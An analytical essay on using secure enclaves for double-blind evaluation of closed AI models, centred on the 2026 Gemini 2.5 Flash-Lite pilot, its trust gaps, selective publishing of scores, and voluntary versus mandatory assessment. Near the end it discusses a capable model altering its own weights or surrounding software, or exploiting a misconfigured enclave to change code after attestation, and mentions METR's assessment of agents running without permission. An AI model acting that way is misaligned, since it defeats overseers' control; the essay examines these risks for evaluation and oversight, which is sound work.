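The security firm Trail of Bits explains in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) that customers have to trust Amazon completely, because it owns both the machines and the key that signs attestations. The firm also compared three ready-made components that go into every enclave with versions it had built from the public source code, and none of the hashes matched. The kernel, the core of the operating system, probably differed because it was configured differently, but the firm gave no explanation for the other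 two. A customer would have to investigate the differences or trust Amazon, though the mismatches are not evidence of tampering.

Amazon argues that its own staff cannot get into machines that run Nitro. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that the design gives no one a way to log in to the host machines or read customers' memory, and that Amazon's contracts confirm this. He also cites 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the newest version keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. This is strong evidence about the software Amazon verified, but an outsider still depends on Amazon's signature for evidence that a particular machine runs that software. For a test of its own Nova models, Amazon would do better to use the AMD enclaves it also rents out.

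Google's own AI chips (TPUs) raise the same difficulty. Google uses them in Private AI Compute, a service that processes private data from people's phones. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the service protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google could still expose their data if it chose to "as a whole organization". They considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip can build in a hidden way to extract data. Phone users may well worry mainly about rogue employees, but an assessor's concern is the organisation itself. The Gemini pilot avoided this problem by using Intel and NVIDIA chips.

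A demanding customer can get a better arrangement from a cloud provider. Apple runs some of its private AI service on Google Cloud, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip that outside researchers can verify. Lugani and Narjala write that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines. A small non-profit assessor would probably lack the bargaining power to get this.

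Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several kinds of enclave so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it puts the test questions and the model weights at greater risk, because one broken enclave would be enough to leak either.

### What auditors found in working systems

A valid attestation does not help much if the software it covers has flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes a review of a system that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, built to summarise users' messages without being able to read them. The auditors found 28 issues before the launch, including eight of high severity.

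Several of these flaws would have let someone defeat the system while the attestation still looked valid. For example, the enclave loaded some settings after the hashing was complete, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code. The attestation also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have copied its attestation and keys and impersonated it indefinitely. The system also relied on the firmware's report of which security updates it had, instead of checking AMD's certificate.

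Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly. It did not fix the other eight, all minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built the system, not to the idea of enclaves, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It also reports that outsiders still could not fully reproduce the software.

The audit is relevant because the potential attacker owned the machines. An assessor who checked only the signature and the hashes would have missed these flaws. Finding them takes specialists, time and the company's cooperation. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute took 100 person-days, and the reviewers still had to rely on Google in places. They lacked permission to check whether a crash would save private data from memory, so Google demonstrated over a shared screen that the data was not saved.

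### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a hash-like commitment to its weights and then prove, for each answer, that those weights produced it. The assessor could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights. Neither Intel nor anyone else would have to vouch for the hardware, so the assessor would no longer need the collusion assumption to establish which model ran.

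But these proofs take a great deal of computation. Schnabl and colleagues, citing work from 2024, describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. In the basic version, the developer also needs to see the questions to compute the answers and proofs, so the benchmark would not stay secret. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, could in principle hide the questions. Anderson and colleagues consider it far too slow for modern AI, which needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such methods can handle.

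Spot checks are cheaper. In the method that *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adapts to AI, the provider first commits to a record of its computation, and an auditor then checks randomly chosen parts. If the provider falsified a fraction f of the steps and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false step is roughly:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the provider falsified 1% of the steps, 300 checks would catch it about 95% of the time, but that falls to about 3% if it falsified only one step in 10,000. Someone also has to recompute the checked steps, which for a closed model requires access to at least some of the secret weights. An outside assessor would probably need an enclave to do this.

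## What did the 2026 test of Gemini on Google Cloud prove?

The Gemini pilot showed that an outside assessor can question a company's closed model without handing over the questions in the usual way. It did not prove that Google was unable to read the questions, because the assessors had to trust Google for part of the code, the operating system, and the check that the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues admit this in their technical report on the pilot, but Google did not mention it in its public announcement.

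### A rehearsal on another company's cloud

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with other people's confidential data, tested the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Nothing in the trial was secret, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset, instead of a confidential test.

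The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. The company acting as the assessed firm therefore owned neither the machine nor the verifier. The researchers wrote that any party could host the enclave and anyone could run the verification service, but that the participants would have to trust whoever ran the service. Google ran it in the Gemini pilot.

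With everyone on a call, the participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the code, approve it and get a result. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time reading and approving things. Participants said they would like something as simple as the padlock icon a web browser shows for a secure connection. After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues still thought that legal agreements and code review held the method back more than computing did.

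Another problem with the rehearsal was that the institute's side could see exactly how GPT-2 was built. This did no harm because GPT-2's design was public, but a company would not accept it for its own model. The researchers listed hiding a model's design as future work, and two years later the Gemini team had only partly solved the problem.

### Who did what in 2026

Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. It consisted of two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different assessors and prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI ran the first test and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second.

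The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an action-oriented think tank. It planned pilot audits to get the practice started, though it does not exactly aim to be an auditor.

| Party | Part in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Google | Supplied the model, the code that ran it, the cloud, and the services that signed and verified the attestation |
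| AVERI | Encrypted the prompts for the first test, decrypted the answers and judged them |
| MLCommons | Supplied unreleased prompts from its AILuminate benchmark for the first test |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran the second test with its own prompts |
| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, the software through which the parties submitted and approved code |

These organisations already had ties to one another. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google, Google DeepMind and AVERI as working-group participants, and half of the technical report's 30 authors give Google as an affiliation.

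### Prompts that no model had seen

MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. The reserve seems to be separate from both of these sets, since models process the private prompts when they take the official test.

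Much less is known about Singapore's test. Trask and colleagues say only that its prompts were private and meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. They do not describe the topics or say who judged the answers.

Google could hardly have trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the reserve prompts, even if the enclave failed. Google had finished training the model before the test began, and the prompts were still secret then if no model had processed them and the suppliers had kept them secret. Google could have trained the model on the public practice prompts, which may be similar. If the enclave kept the reserve prompts secret during the test, MLCommons can use them again in the next one.

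This benefits a benchmark owner, because good prompts are expensive and each ordinary test exposes some of them. But it does so only if the enclave kept the prompts from Google, which an assessor cannot easily confirm afterwards. The only sign of a leak might be a suspiciously good score for some future model, and that model could also have improved without the leaked prompts.

### From agreement to answer

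The machine was a rented computer in Confidential Space, Google's enclave service. It had an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology, and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure for a double-blind evaluation in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The assessor gathers its prompts and its evaluation code. They agree to work together.
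2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This gives it a single extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party uses PySyft to request an attestation of the software in the enclave.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real material and code, with any secret parts of the code hidden.
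6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts use only approved operations.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever parties they chose when they submitted it.

In the Gemini pilot, Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and Google's own model-serving software produced the answers inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues do not say which party started the enclave. Google could shut it down as the owner of the cloud, but it is unclear whether Google could also do so as a participant in the test.

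This procedure does not prove that the weights in the enclave were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Trask and colleagues describe no link between them and the weights Google's customers use. The model was already on sale, so AVERI could have asked the enclave and the public service the same harmless questions and compared the answers, keeping the real prompts secret. The technical report describes no such comparison. There is no particular reason to think that Google used a different model, but the only evidence that it used the right one is its own statement.

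### Who judged the answers?

AVERI's staff judged the answers in the first test. AILuminate normally uses specialised AI models to decide whether each answer violates the standard, as described in MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. AVERI also received and decrypted the answers, although the technical report's diagram of the general framework shows the assessor receiving only aggregate figures from the enclave.

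Because people outside Google read the answers on their own machines, Google had no opportunity to alter the scoring, and AVERI did not have to put any secret scoring method into the enclave. But human judgements vary, and the technical report does not say how many people judged, whether two people read the same answer, or how they settled disagreements. AVERI's figures would not be directly comparable with official AILuminate grades even if it applied AILuminate's criteria perfectly, because those grades depend on different prompts and judges.

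The arrangement also disadvantages Google. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Without seeing them, a developer cannot tell which responses were faulty, so it cannot easily fix the faults, and it cannot object if the assessor has misjudged a response. AVERI could describe the faults in general terms, but the more detail it gives, the more it reveals about the prompts.

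### Three departures from the design

Trask and colleagues describe a design in which neither party has to take the other's word for anything important. They describe it in the present tense, as something they have achieved, and explain where the pilot fell short only later, in a discussion of future directions.

| | In the design | In the pilot | What the assessor had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
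| Code that runs the model | Hidden parts use only approved operations | AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code or restrict it to approved operations | That this code did not send the prompts out |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same hash | The source is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds | That Google built the system from that source |
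| Attestation | Each party verifies it independently | Google's services signed and verified it | That Google's services were honest and worked correctly |

Gemini uses some operations that Google wrote and keeps secret. To satisfy the design, Google would have had to run the model using only operations from open-source libraries, which the team decided was too large an engineering job for the project. According to the technical report, AVERI knew about the problem and accepted the setup. The report does not say whether MLCommons, which owned the prompts, or Singapore's institute did the same.

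The code that runs a model has to read the questions to answer them, so a hidden function in that code could copy them to a place where other software picks them up and sends them out of the enclave. This could also happen by accident, because companies' serving software often keeps logs and someone might forget to remove a logging function. A code review should catch that kind of mistake.

Some features of the pilot reduce this risk. Google's software exchanged data with the other programs over a channel that works only within one machine. That would not stop a hidden function from opening another connection, and the technical report does not explain what would have blocked one. The attestation also included a hash of Google's software, which committed Google to a particular version. In a dispute, Google could let a trusted outsider examine the code matching that hash. This might discourage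 deliberate cheating, if the attestation itself was genuine.

Google publishes the source code of the operating system that Confidential Space uses and the hashes of the finished builds, and outsiders have validated the process that produces them. But each build takes Google's private signing keys as an input, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a different hash. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running a version Google had approved, but not that this version came from the published source with nothing added.

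This is probably the least worrying of the three gaps. Google publishes the hashes for all its customers. To give AVERI a doctored version, it would have had to either publish an extra hash, which someone might notice, or get the verifier to accept a hash that was not on the list. Google also ran the verifier, which would have made the second option easier.

Trask and colleagues write that relying on Google to sign and verify the attestation "increases the trust placed in it". This seems to understate the problem, because a cloud provider that verifies its own enclave may not need the chip maker's help to cheat. In the worst case, Google could have run the test on an ordinary machine whose memory it could read, and its service could have reported that machine as a genuine enclave.

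Checking the NVIDIA GPU would not necessarily have exposed this. The pilot's software included NVIDIA's tools for doing so, but the prompts pass through the Intel side of the machine first, and software there can read them before they reach the GPU. Confirming that the GPU is genuine therefore does not protect the prompts if the report about the rest of the computer is false.

It would have been reckless for Google to falsify a security product that it sells to other companies in order to obtain some safety prompts. Several teams would have had to cooperate, and none of the accounts suggests that this happened. But the pilot was meant to replace such reasoning about Google's motives with technical proof, and it did not do that for the verifier.

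The verifier also looks like the easiest gap to close. Google's customers can now use Intel's verification service instead, although that option may have come too late for the pilot. NVIDIA has a service that checks evidence from the GPU together with evidence from an Intel or AMD processor. Neither service would close the other two gaps.

Trask and colleagues promise only that future work will "revisit these security improvements and inference implementation tasks". They set no date and do not commit Google to using an outside verifier or making its builds reproducible in the next test.

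### "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts"

That sentence comes from Google's announcement, by Isaac and colleagues, who also write that Google and the assessor can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model remain private. They refer readers to the technical report for details but do not mention that AVERI could not inspect all the code or that Google verified its own enclave. OpenMined's claim that Google DeepMind "was unable to see" the prompts and responses also omits these limits.

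Google could not see the prompts unless its secret code, its operating system or its verification service did something the assessors could not check. This is still better than ordinary interface access, because a Google engineer could not have come across AVERI's prompts in the usual logs. The pilot seems to be a large improvement against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common kind, though the uninspected code leaves some doubt. It gives much weaker protection against a deliberate decision by Google as a company to read the prompts.

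The other half of Google's claim, that the assessor could not see the weights, has better support. Google owned the machines, wrote the code that handled the weights and ran the verifier, so it could check for itself that the weights were safe. AVERI's prompts were on the same machine under the same controls, and AVERI owned neither. Google and AVERI had equal rights to approve code in PySyft, but Google had far more power over everything PySyft ran on.

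Google calls the pilot the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The qualifications matter because other teams had already used enclaves for similar purposes. Besides the 2024 rehearsal, Trask and colleagues mention a project that evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, described its work with the organisation Pour Demain in June, and argued that attestation lets an auditor and an AI lab agree on a computation without having to trust each other. Trask and colleagues believe the Gemini pilot was the first to test a leading developer's closed language model on another organisation's closed benchmark, where both sides risked exposing something they wanted to keep secret.

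### A test without a score

The technical report contains no safety scores from either test, and neither do Google's and OpenMined's announcements. The report does not state how often Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a dangerous answer, whether it did worse on cyberattacks than on hate speech, or how it compared with other models. A bank deciding whether to use the model would learn that somebody had tested it unusually carefully, but not whether it had done well.

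MLCommons' rules may partly explain why the scores were left out. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, publishing unofficial results from any part of an AILuminate test is "strictly prohibited", and only results that MLCommons itself publishes from its official test count as official. Results from a selection of reserve prompts, judged by AVERI's staff, would seem to fall under this ban. Such a rule is sensible, since a company could otherwise run the test on easy prompts and advertise the result. However, MLCommons was a partner in the pilot and could presumably have made an exception. The rule also does not explain why the results of Singapore's test, which used the institute's own prompts, are missing. Trask and colleagues give no reason for leaving the scores out, but they may have regarded the pilot as a trial of the method and not of the model.

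The report does not give the number of prompts either, and a score would mean little without it. If 4 answers out of 100 had broken the rules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. With 40 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 5%. Human judges can read only a limited number of answers, so the first test may well have been small.

The pilot also did not produce a published measurement of speed. The technical report's figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. The actual overhead depends on what the assessor does. In the Pour Demain trial, the software that let the auditors look at the model's internal activity added a few percentage points at most. A setting that made the model run its operations one at a time, instead of in a prepared sequence, had a larger effect.

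### Would it work for a larger model?

The tested model ran on a single GPU, but the most advanced models need many. Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. That would bring a new risk for the developer. The team behind the 2024 rehearsal warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model works, even if nobody could read them.

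Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test highly capable models, for example in cybersecurity. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This seems inconsistent with their own account of attestation, in which the machine hashes each layer of software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that found a similar weakness could presumably do the same. To catch it, the enclave would need to keep checking its software while the model ran, which the pilot did not test.

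So far, the method has protected a small model that was no longer new. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* refers to a preview version from June 2025. Google published test results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* in March 2026, five months before it announced the pilot.

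## What difference does it make that the assessment is voluntary?

Google volunteered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the pilot. No law obliged it to, and it could have offered a different model, waited another year or declined altogether. Even a perfect enclave can only prove what happened in one test. The company still makes several choices outside it:

| Choice | In the Gemini pilot | What a perfect enclave could prove |
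|---|---|---|
| Whether to take a test | Google agreed to two | Nothing about the tests that a company refuses |
| Which model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Which files the machine loaded |
| When | Google announced the tests 14 months after the model's preview | That the run was recent |
| On what | Google accepted prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and a second set on harms in Singapore | Which questions the machine processed, but not which topics the parties left out |
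| Whether the result appears | Google's announcement and the technical report give no scores | That a published score is genuine |

Assessors can negotiate these choices, but they usually have little leverage. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then got four days. Under AEF-1, a standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An assessor can refuse such terms, but the company may then release the model without any outside test.

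### Why test a small model from 2025?

Google may have had innocent reasons for its choice. The 2024 rehearsal used a public model and public questions, so the pilot was the first time either side risked exposing real secrets. It makes sense to test a new system on a small model first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU, so the partners did not yet have to connect several enclaves. A leak of an older, cheaper model's weights would also have done Google less harm.

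A critic would point out that a bad result would also have harmed Google less. Few customers would abandon Google because an ageing budget model gave some dangerous answers, but Google could still take credit for opening its models to outside scrutiny. In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues call the model "a Gemini Flash Lite model", without a version number, so a reader could easily assume it was the latest one, although Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had been in preview since March.

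The innocent explanation seems more likely for the choice of model. It doesn't directly explain why Google used version 2.5 when 3.1 was available, but legal agreements and code review took up much of the effort, and the partners may well have settled on a model before March. It accounts less well for the missing scores, since people testing new machinery can still report what it measured. Google's next choice of model will be better evidence. If clusters of enclaves become practical and Google still submits only small, old models, the critical reading will look much stronger.

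Whatever the motive for choosing Flash-Lite, testing it gives little evidence about larger models. A larger model may know more about weapons or hacking, so its dangerous answers could be more useful to an attacker, but it may also be better at refusing.

### One published score, 27 attempts

A company can also test many models and publish one result. The organisers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some companies test variants privately and did not require them to publish every score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of the leaderboard's head-to-head contests between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to companies. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10.

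Trask and colleagues write that the company with 27 variants then published the top scorer. That is a reasonable inference, but Singh and colleagues did not observe it, because they could not see the private scores. They did measure how much a second attempt helps, by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

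Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which built the Aya models and competes with Meta and Google. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on anyone's opinion of Meta. Their simulation of larger numbers of variants is harder to use because the paper reports conflicting gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

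A simple calculation gives a better idea of the effect. Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score differs from μ by a random error. The errors are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the company publishes only the highest score. For n variants, the expected value of that score is approximately:

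μ + σ × Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. With n = 27, p is 26.625 / 27.25, or 0.977, and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.0. The published score is therefore about two standard deviations too high on average, even though the company has not improved its model. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring that far above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 46%.

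On Chatbot Arena, the two identical copies had error margins of about 21 points in each direction. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then score roughly 21 points above its true score, which is more than the gap between the two identical copies.

The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose 27 versions of the bank's chatbot all break the rules on 4% of prompts, and the company tests each on 1,000 prompts. The standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The version with the best result would appear to break the rules on about 2.8% of prompts, and the bank would have no reason to doubt the figure.

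If every version answers the same questions, their errors are probably correlated, because an easy set raises all their scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the advantage of picking the best from 2.0 to about 1.4 standard deviations. If the versions really differ in quality, the best score will tend to be higher, but part of its lead will be real. To tell luck from quality, a reader needs at least the number of versions, and preferably all their scores. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently.

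Private testing also gave companies more of the users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

A double-blind evaluation would remove this second benefit, because the developer would not see the questions. The first benefit would remain, because a company could still run 27 sealed tests, get a valid attestation for each, and publish only one.

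### How well do companies keep voluntary promises?

Companies could limit these choices by promising in advance to let outsiders test their models and to report the results. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight commitments of this general kind from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The first was to conduct internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

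In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 items and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if the researchers found public documents from the company showing it had done what it promised. The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 items. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the next five places, each with at least 60%, and Apple came last with 13%.

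These scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. The average score for protecting model weights was just 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but the researchers acknowledge that a company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it. They also note that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, so an outsider cannot distinguish a company that broke one from a company that kept it without saying so. The scores also cannot show how much of this the companies would have done without making the promises.

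The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Amazon and Microsoft, which own both clouds and models, are not among the six. Each company that signed promised four layers of oversight:

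1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method.

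The wording of the third layer is also narrower than it first appears. As quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, the outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends its controls to do. An auditor could arguably satisfy this clause by checking the company's procedures, without asking a model any questions.

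Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the accord's published wording supports her objection.

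### A government test with secret rules

A separate voluntary scheme gives the US government a role in testing. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Thirty days would just cover the 20 business days in the assessors' standard, if the testers could start immediately.

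The White House finalised the framework for these tests in August, and it covers the hacking capabilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to follow the pattern of evaluations already under way. Outsiders could not confirm this because the White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

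The day before, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum had asked Trump to release the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security. But they argue that the public should know the standards and structure of the tests, and that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones.

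Keeping individual questions secret keeps a test useful, but if the criteria are secret, a reader who learns that a model "passed" would not know what standard it had met. The government has no cloud or model to sell, so it may be a more disinterested assessor than a company's chosen partner. For a bank, though, a secret procedure could be less informative than the Gemini pilot, whose procedure is public.

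### What does the law require?

The EU comes closest to making outside assessment mandatory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but lets developers do this themselves. NPR describes outside evaluation as a recommendation under the Act. Companies may also sign the EU's 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or when they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Google has signed the code.

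The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. In March 2026 it published draft rules for these evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains that the Commission could demand access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's employees can use. It could also make the developer switch off logging that would track the test. Uuk supports these powers and works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

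Access to hosting infrastructure matters a great deal when the developer owns the cloud. The Commission could examine the machines on which Gemini runs, including the parts that AVERI had to take on trust. Combined ownership might even make this easier, because a demand to Google would cover both the model and the data centre, whereas Anthropic would have to involve Amazon or another supplier.

Uuk also identifies gaps in the draft, which contains no minimum length for an evaluation and no duty to publish the outcome. The Commission could therefore compel a test whose result the public never sees. He wants the rules to state clearly that the Commission can test a model with and without its safeguards. Otherwise, a developer might offer only the version it prepared for release.

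In the United States, law and proposals differ mainly in whether a company must have an outside assessment or merely disclose one:

- **California** requires large developers to cover third-party evaluations in their transparency reports, under a law of September 2025 that Alston & Bird summarise. This duty is about disclosure, so a company with no outside evaluation to report could presumably still comply.
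- **Illinois** has gone further. Its legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, written in June 2026.
- **Congress** has a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which a federal centre would license independent verification organisations, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. IAPP reports that large developers would need an audit twice a year.

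The federal draft would create a national duty to undergo audits, but it would also block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to ML Strategies. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasises that the licensed organisations would have to examine the models themselves, and that attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Fathom campaigns for this kind of organisation. The federal text is a discussion draft with no legal force, and Congress could change any of these provisions.

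Under a second federal text, *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it. A company could then give an assessor access to a model before release without triggering any duties that come with deployment.

Other proposals would keep assessment voluntary but reward it. California's SB 813 would give some legal immunity to companies that prove they meet safety standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor agreed in June 2026 to coordinate it with AB 1405, a bill on standards for outside assessors. Immunity gives companies a reason to take part, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

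When the six companies signed the accord at the end of September, NPR reported that no law then in force required developers to submit to outside evaluation. A different EU law requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms.

### What is the case for voluntary schemes?

Disclosure can sometimes work without a law requiring it. Suppose customers know that every company has a test score. The company with the best score publishes it, customers think less of the companies that stay silent, and the second-best company then has a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its score is the lowest.

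Voluntary assessment works only if customers know that the scores exist. A bank that sees no safety score for a chatbot cannot tell whether the developer did badly, never took a test or agreed not to publish. The developer may also have taken 27 tests and be waiting for a better result. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal, and customers can currently learn little from most companies' silence.

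The stronger case for voluntary schemes is that nobody yet knows how to write a good mandatory test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem, and reports that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. A law that fixed the method too early might make companies repeat a poor test for years. Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the 2023 commitments turned out, also note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk.

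The Gemini pilot is a good example of such learning. Google and its partners found that closed code, builds that outsiders could not reproduce and the use of Google's own verifier kept the test from being fully independent. A legislator could hardly have specified solutions to these problems before someone tried the method on a real closed model. The partners also ran two tests while most of the American proposals were still bills or drafts.

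A voluntary assessment can also give access to assessors who have no legal right to it. AVERI is a private non-profit and could not have ordered Google to load Gemini's weights into an enclave. Singapore's institute belongs to a government, but it would probably have struggled to compel an American company to do so. Both tested a closed model with unreleased prompts. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, and the institute used its own. Google could still refuse to let them test its next model.

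## How independent are the assessors?

An assessor that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. According to NPR, the research organisation METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets to work with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing it uses. METR wrote that these benefits give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

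METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains how this incentive affected one assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. METR then judged whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR also set itself a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships, and stands by its conclusions.

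METR mentions leaving out weak claims only when they were unflattering, so the report may be slightly more favorable to the companies than the evidence was, even though leaving out weak claims is usually good practice. The option to withdraw silently is more serious, because a reader knows that four companies finished but not whether a fifth started and withdrew. A bank choosing between Gemini and ChatGPT would also want the comparison that METR avoided.

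### Which ties does a cloud business strengthen?

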